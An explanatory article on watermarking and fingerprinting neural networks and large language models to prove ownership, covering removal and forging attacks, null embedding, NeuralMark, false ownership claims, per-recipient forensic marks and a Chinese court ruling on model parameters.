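People who check language models for copying often use "fingerprint" to mean either a mark the owner adds or a trait the model already has. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes several kinds. Some owners train the model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, much like a trigger set, while others mark the weights. A third method, TRAP, leaves the model unchanged. The owner searches for a string of text that makes this model give a chosen answer while other models answer at random.

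In models such as LLaMA, another symmetry lets a pirate change marked weights without changing the model's output. Each block reads the hidden vector, adds something to it and passes it on. The model scales the vector to a fixed length before each reading. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so a pirate can rotate everything the model writes to the vector and reverse the rotation wherever the model reads it. For example, if the hidden vector is (3, 4) and a row of the last layer is (1, 2), the score is 3 · 1 + 4 · 2 = 11. After a quarter turn they are (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), and the score is still 11.

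In LLaMA 7B, such a rotation can mix all 4,096 entries of the hidden vector, which changes nearly every weight without any training. The pirate first has to merge the scale factors in the normalisation layers into the matrices that follow them. But the owner can calculate the rotation by comparing the two models' tables of token vectors. Each table has 32,000 rows, and 4,096 linearly independent rows are enough. As with image classifiers, the owner needs the original model to do this.

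Fingerprints in a model's answers are better suited to detecting a pirate who sells only API access. *SIF* (2026), which covers models that handle both pictures and text, assumes that the thief has every parameter and the developer can only query the stolen model. Its fingerprints resemble normal inputs in meaning, which should make them harder to refuse.

*EverTracer* (2025) checks whether a model has memorised certain texts, which requires some information about the probabilities the model assigns. A pirate can block this check by returning only words, and loses nothing by doing so. The paper reports that its fingerprint was robust to pruning and to merging, which combines the weights of two models, but acknowledges that its tests were limited. They didn't include MEraser, a 2025 method for removing fingerprints based on secret prompts, and the paper reports no known systematic study of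 attacks that deliberately erase memorised text. The results for image triggers suggest that such attacks could do much more damage than ordinary changes do.

Pirates can also afford more retraining with a large language model, because training one from scratch costs so much. They could spend many times what it costs to fine-tune a small classifier and still avoid nearly all of what the owner spent on training.

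### Can anyone prove that a mark will survive?

No watermark in the weights can survive every attack, because a pirate can always distil the stolen model into a new network with different weights. With unlimited computing power, a pirate could also remove any watermark that has no effect on the outputs. Suppose two versions of a network carry different messages but give the same output for every input. The pirate could list all networks in a fixed order and replace either version with the first one that gives those outputs. The replacement would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't contain either message. In practice, this search would take far too long.

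Some methods guarantee that a watermark will survive, but only under narrow conditions. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Bansal and others that averages over many slightly altered versions of the network during training. It guarantees that the trigger watermark will survive any sufficiently small change to the parameters. A pirate can make larger changes, though, and *Class-feature Watermark* lists this method as vulnerable to all three main types of removal: reconstructing the triggers, pruning neurons and training the network to forget the watermark.

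*Class-feature Watermark* also contains a theorem about entanglement, which it measures as the lowest similarity in any layer between the network's average internal values for triggers and for ordinary data. The theorem shows that, in a simple fully connected network, high entanglement forces another quantity to be high, one that earlier work had linked to resistance against removal. This does not prove that removal is hard. The paper's own attack removed most of two highly entangled marks and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

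Cryptography might allow an owner to hide a mark so well that nobody could find it, even with every parameter. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues defined this property, white-box undetectability, to mean that no efficient test can distinguish a marked network from an unmarked one. According to Ngo and colleagues, the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works only for a special training method called Random Fourier Features, which modern networks seldom use. A pirate could still destroy an undetectable mark without finding it, by fine-tuning or distilling the network.

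## Can a watermark prove who owns a copy and who leaked it?

A watermark can survive everything a pirate does to a network and still fail to prove who owns it, because the pirate may be able to show a watermark too. If two people each have a key that extracts a clear message from the same weights, a judge needs other evidence to decide between them.

### Finding a key that fits

In Uchida's scheme, an unmarked network is very unlikely to match a message if the owner fixed the key and the message in advance. But a forger can make up a message and then look for a key that extracts it from the stolen weights, without changing the weights.

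This is very easy if the forger may choose any numbers for the key. For each bit, the forger draws a random row of the key. If the total has the wrong sign for that bit (positive for a 1, negative for a 0), they reverse every sign in the row, which reverses the total as well. Take the four averaged weights from the earlier example (0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4), from which the owner's key reads 110. A forger who would rather read 001 could do this:

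| Bit wanted | Random row | Total | Row the forger keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.8 | −1, −1, −1, 1 | −0.8 |
| 0 | −1, 1, 1, 1 | −1.0 | the same | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, −1, 1 | −0.4 | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.4 |

For a 256-bit message and the 576 averaged weights in Uchida's experiment, forging a key takes 147,456 multiplications and about 128 reversals, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Training may have pushed the owner's totals further from zero than the forger's, but the forger can draw more rows and keep the ones whose totals are furthest from zero.

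*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) uses a slower method that trains the key while the weights stay fixed. The forged keys recovered every bit of a made-up message, both in Uchida's scheme and in a more recent one. Trigger sets are no harder to forge, since the pirate can record the stolen network's answers to 100 unusual pictures and claim they are secret labels.

### Planting a second mark

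The pirate can also embed a real watermark of their own by training the stolen network a little further, which is called overwriting. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) overwrote networks watermarked with Adi's trigger sets, using 5,000 of the original training images. On CIFAR-10, after ten passes through the data, the network gave the secret answer to 98% of the pirate's triggers and 98% of the owner's, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On handwritten digits, the network gave the secret answer to 93% of the pirate's triggers but 49% of the owner's.

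Adi and colleagues suggested that further training would show which of two marks came first, because the later one should fade sooner. Li and colleagues repeated that test and found the opposite. On average across three of their tasks, the model still gave about 82% of the answers for the pirate's mark after further training, and 57% of those for the owner's.

A judge could instead ask both sides for a working version of the model with no watermark, as Lee and colleagues propose. The owner can supply one, but the pirate can't unless they have removed the owner's mark, in which case they would have sold the clean version and avoided the dispute. *SEW* (2026) relies on a similar argument. This test seems to work well against a pirate who adds a second mark, as long as the owner kept a clean version or can afford to train one. It works much less well against forging, because a key that fits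 the unchanged weights fits the owner's file equally well.

*DeepTracer* (2025) reports that a pirate's second mark disappeared when the pirate also trained a surrogate. The surrogates gave the owner's secret answers at least 95% of the time, but gave the pirate's only about as often as expected by chance. The pirate could presumably avoid this by planting the mark after training the surrogate.

### Null embedding

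Li and colleagues tried to design a watermark that makes a second one destructive. The owner picks a small block of pixels, six by six in most of the tests, and a pattern of black and white for it. The network normally receives pixel values between 0 and 1. During training, the owner also shows it pictures in which the white pixels of the block are 2,000 and the black ones −2,000. The network has to give the correct label anyway, which Li and colleagues call a null embedding. When the owner swaps black and white, the network has to give a secret label instead. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

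*L* = ℓ(*x*, *y*) + α · ℓ(*x* with the swapped pattern, secret label) + β · ℓ(*x* with the pattern, *y*)

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, and ℓ the usual classification error. The weights α and β set the importance of the two watermark terms.

Values this large would normally overwhelm the rest of the picture, so the hypothesis is that the network has to learn to ignore them in this one arrangement when it classifies. Training it on a second pattern, which needs a different arrangement, would then ruin what it learned under the first. The experiments fit this hypothesis. Li and colleagues made 500 attempts to plant a pirate's mark on each of six tasks, including face and speech recognition. On average, the networks' accuracy fell to between 11% and 36%, and the pirate's mark still failed the check. On handwritten digits, a pirate with all the training data needed about ten times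 as much training as someone training a network from scratch.

To tie the mark to a person, the owner signs a text containing their name and the date with a private key. Hash functions, which scramble data into fixed-length codes that nobody can practically reverse, then turn the signature into the pattern, its position and the secret label. This link is weaker for small pictures, which have less room for large patterns. The digit networks have 2³⁶ patterns, 484 positions and 10 labels, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A pirate who learned the owner's pattern could keep changing their own text until their signature produced the same one. This would take a lot of computation, but much less than breaking the hash function.

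The owner must build the mark in when training begins, and can't change it or add it to a finished model. The mark lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on average and by two points on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to test it on ImageNet-sized models, and they left tests on text for later work. A pirate's service could also clip every pixel value to between 0 and 1. Ordinary customers would notice nothing, but clipping would remove the pattern from the owner's test pictures, so the owner would need access to the network itself to check for the mark.

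### NeuralMark

Yao, Song and Jin's NeuralMark works on the weights and counters the forger's main advantage, the freedom to choose the key. The owner draws a random key and hashes it to produce a 256-bit message. Changing one number in the key changes the whole message unpredictably, so a forger can't adjust the key step by step until it fits.

The owner also uses the message to choose which weights will carry it. The owner repeats it along the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. With 16 weights and the message 1010, this keeps the odd-numbered weights. A second round applies the message to those eight and keeps 1, 5, 9 and 13. A pirate with the message 0110 would keep 3, 6, 11 and 14, so the two marks use different weights. In a real layer some overlap remains, but it roughly halves with each round. Yao and colleagues normally use four rounds for image classifiers,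 average the remaining weights in groups, and embed the message much as Uchida does.

Hashing the key would not be enough if the owner could select the weights freely. Yao and colleagues show that a forger could use a key in which each row picks out a single weight, hash the key to get a message, and then select a positive weight for every 1 and a negative weight for every 0. The forger could then extract the message without error. NeuralMark prevents this because the message determines which weights are selected.

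A claim succeeds if the key hashes to the message and at least 227 of the 256 bits match. If the hash behaves like a random function, a forged key has less than a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance (about 3 in 10³⁹) of passing. The forging experiment adds little to this calculation, since it checked only ten random marks, which matched about half the bits.

The overwriting tests are more informative. In them, the pirate took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained it on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes while embedding their own watermark.

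| Pirate's settings | Owner's bits read correctly, Uchida | Accuracy | Owner's bits read correctly, NeuralMark | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same embedding strength as the owner | 100% | 93.3% | 100% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 times the strength | 53.9% | 92.9% | 100% | 93.1% |
| 5 times the learning rate | 73.0% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| 10 times the learning rate | 62.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
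| 100 times the learning rate | 47.3% | 79.7% | 50.8% | 75.2% |

NeuralMark failed only when the attack had also badly damaged the network. But the pirate's own mark read perfectly in all these tests, so NeuralMark protects the owner's mark without preventing a second one. NeuralMark also selects weights by their position in the file, so reordering the neurons should make the owner's mark unreadable until the owner restores their order. Yao and colleagues don't include this among their attacks. They also assume a fully trusted verifier, since anyone who learns the key also learns which weights to change.

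### Registering a date

The simplest way to choose between two valid marks is to check which came first. Before releasing the model, the owner can publish a cryptographic commitment to the key, the message and the model on a public board that records the date. Adi and colleagues use this kind of commitment for triggers. A pirate can't forge a key or plant a mark before they have the network, so their commitment will have a later date.

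*DAWN* (2019) includes a rule of this kind, under which the earliest published commitment wins. But as Li and colleagues point out, a pirate who registers before a careless owner would also win under this rule. Registration costs almost nothing, so companies seem to have little reason to skip it.

### Claims against innocent models

A registration date doesn't protect people from an accuser who prepares in advance. The attack in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes on adversarial examples, even if their designers never had contact. The accuser trains a network, makes pictures that several networks misclassify in the same way, and registers them as secret triggers. Later, the accuser claims to own every network that gives the expected wrong answers.

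Whether this works depends on how many matches a judge requires. Liu and colleagues considered a strict pass mark, equal to the lowest score among real copies, and a moderate one, equal to the average of the scores of copies and independent networks. The table shows how independent networks scored when their architecture and training data both differed from the accuser's.

| Watermark design | Innocent network | Moderate pass mark | Strict pass mark | Innocent network's score |
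|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | CIFAR-10 classifier | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
| Entangled Watermarks | CIFAR-10 classifier | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| DAWN | CIFAR-10 classifier | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Adi | Amazon's Rekognition | 42.4% | 59.0% | 68.4% |

Rekognition is a commercial service that analyses faces, and the accusers knew nothing about its design or training data. Making the false triggers took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, plus the time to train a few networks. (The paper's text lists only one design that resisted false claims at the strict pass mark, but its table shows that DAWN also did in the case above.) *FIT-Print* (2025) uses a simple attack to show that fingerprints have the same weakness.

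A judge can catch a dishonest accuser in a few ways. The most practical is probably to train several independent networks and run the triggers on them. If these innocent networks also look like copies, the triggers are worthless as evidence. The judge could also choose the triggers, but then every owner would have to involve the judge before releasing a model. A developer who worries about false claims can train a network to resist adversarial examples. This training reduced the innocent CIFAR-10 network's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy by three points, and the score was still above the moderate pass mark for Adi's design.

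A dated commitment should work better for weight watermarks, which Liu and colleagues didn't study. An accuser can't fit a key to weights that don't exist yet, so an innocent network should match only about half the bits. But an accuser who may choose the key freely could fit one to a popular public model, register it, and then claim the networks that other people fine-tune from that model. Deriving the message from the key with a hash, as NeuralMark does, should prevent this.

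### Recording where a copy came from

If every copy of a model carries the same watermark, the watermark can't show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues propose a forensic watermark that differs from server to server. It is a 128-bit record of the time and the data centre or server, which the owner writes into the weights of one layer. An error-correcting code first adds extra bits so that the owner can still read the record if some bits change.

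The owner spreads the bits over randomly chosen weights, changing each weight by

γ = 6σ/√*R*

where σ is the typical spread of the layer's weights and *R* is the number of weights chosen. Suppose the owner reads a bit by adding up *R* weights with secret plus and minus signs. The original weights mostly cancel and leave a random total of about σ√*R*. The changes all push in the same direction and add up to γ*R*, or 6σ√*R*, which is six times as much. With 10,000 weights, each has to move by only 6% of the spread.

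To help the mark survive further training, Brown and colleagues calculate how training on one batch of text would change the layer's weights, and remove the part of the mark that lies in that direction. The whole calculation takes 0.1 seconds on a data-centre GPU once the weights and text are loaded, so a company could mark each server's copy separately. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the coded bits were wrong, and Brown and colleagues report that the code recovered the record without errors.

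These figures are not quite consistent. The stated code, BCH(511,447), has 511 bits, 64 of which are check bits. At this length, correcting each wrong bit takes about nine check bits, so the code can correct about seven errors, but a 3% error rate would produce about 15. If errors were independent and reached 3%, the code would recover the record less than 2% of the time. Probably, either the actual error rate was well below 3% or the code was a shortened version that omits the unused data bits. A shortened code with 192 bits could tolerate 3.6%, but the description doesn't mention one. In any case, more check bits would easily fix the problem. A 128-bit record in a 511-bit code leaves room for 383, enough to correct at least 42 errors by the same rule.

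More seriously, Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate removal. Even the thief they describe would do more damage than their test did, because repairing the smaller model after compression took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as the test used. A thief could also rotate the model's hidden vector, and the owner would then have to undo the rotation before reading the record.

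### When recipients compare copies

An owner who gives a model to customers or outside researchers can mark each copy with the recipient's number in the same way, as Mistral may have done with its leaked model. *DAWN* does something similar for surrogates by registering a separate set of false answers for each API customer. A distiller who spreads queries across thousands of accounts would presumably learn only a little of each set.

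Marks that differ create a new weakness, because recipients can compare their copies. Everything except the marks is identical, so any difference shows where a mark is. Suppose three recipients have these weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient A | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Recipient B | 0.50 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Recipient C | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.07 |
| Majority | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

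Taking the majority value for each weight removes all three marks without reducing accuracy. A thief who copied the same layer from three servers could do the same if each server's mark used different weights.

Averaging the copies is less effective. If a mark starts at six times the noise, averaging six copies reduces it to about the level of the noise, and the owner misreads about 16% of the bits. But an owner with a list of recipients can compare the leaked copy with each recipient's 511-bit code without decoding the record. The six guilty recipients would each match about 430 bits, while an innocent one would match about 256, give or take 11.

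To prevent the majority attack, the owner can put every recipient's mark in the same weights, so that the copies differ only where the recipients' bits differ. Recipients who compare their copies can't detect the bits on which they all agree. With random codes, two recipients agree on half the bits, three on a quarter and five on about 6%, and the owner can look for guilty recipients using those shared bits. Cryptographers designed codes for this problem to protect films and software. The required code length grows roughly with the square of the number of people who cooperate, but a layer with millions of weights should have enough room.

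Even a watermark read without error shows only which recipient's copy was leaked, not who leaked it. An intruder may have taken the copy from the recipient's computer. The owner also knows every recipient's mark and could have leaked the copy themselves, so a recipient can always raise that possibility. Access records would help settle such a dispute.

### Taking the evidence to court

An owner who suspects a commercial service normally can't see its parameters, so the evidence has to come in two stages.

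In the first, the owner tests the service with secret triggers. An independent witness should record the exchange, because the pirate may replace the model as soon as they hear of the claim. The owner should also hold some triggers back, since a pirate who has seen them can train the network to forget them. Li and colleagues suggest embedding several marks and revealing only one per dispute.

If this evidence is strong enough, the owner can ask a court to order the pirate to hand over the model. An expert then checks the dated commitment, lines up the model's neurons with those of the owner's original, and reads the weight watermark. The expert must also check that the pirate handed over the right model. In *DAWN*, the judge compares the model's answers with the service's on the trigger inputs. Comparing exact probabilities on random inputs as well would be safer, because a pirate could hand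 over a surrogate of the stolen network. The surrogate might repeat the trigger answers without containing the weight watermark, but it would be unlikely to reproduce the service's probabilities exactly.

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a watermark in a neural network is good evidence. The closest case is from China, where Douyin, TikTok's sister app, sued the company Yiruike over a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment in Douyin's favour. According to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025), the court found that Yiruike had unlawfully built the model's architecture and parameters into its own camera app. The court protected the model under unfair competition law, not copyright (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*,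 2025). China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the ruling as the first in China to treat a model's structure and parameters as protected competitive interests.

The ruling gives Chinese owners a legal basis for claiming the parameters themselves. If a rival's file contains millions of the same parameters in the same order, that is stronger evidence of copying than a 256-bit watermark message. A watermark is more useful when the pirate has changed the parameters, or when both sides say they trained the model first and only one registered a key.
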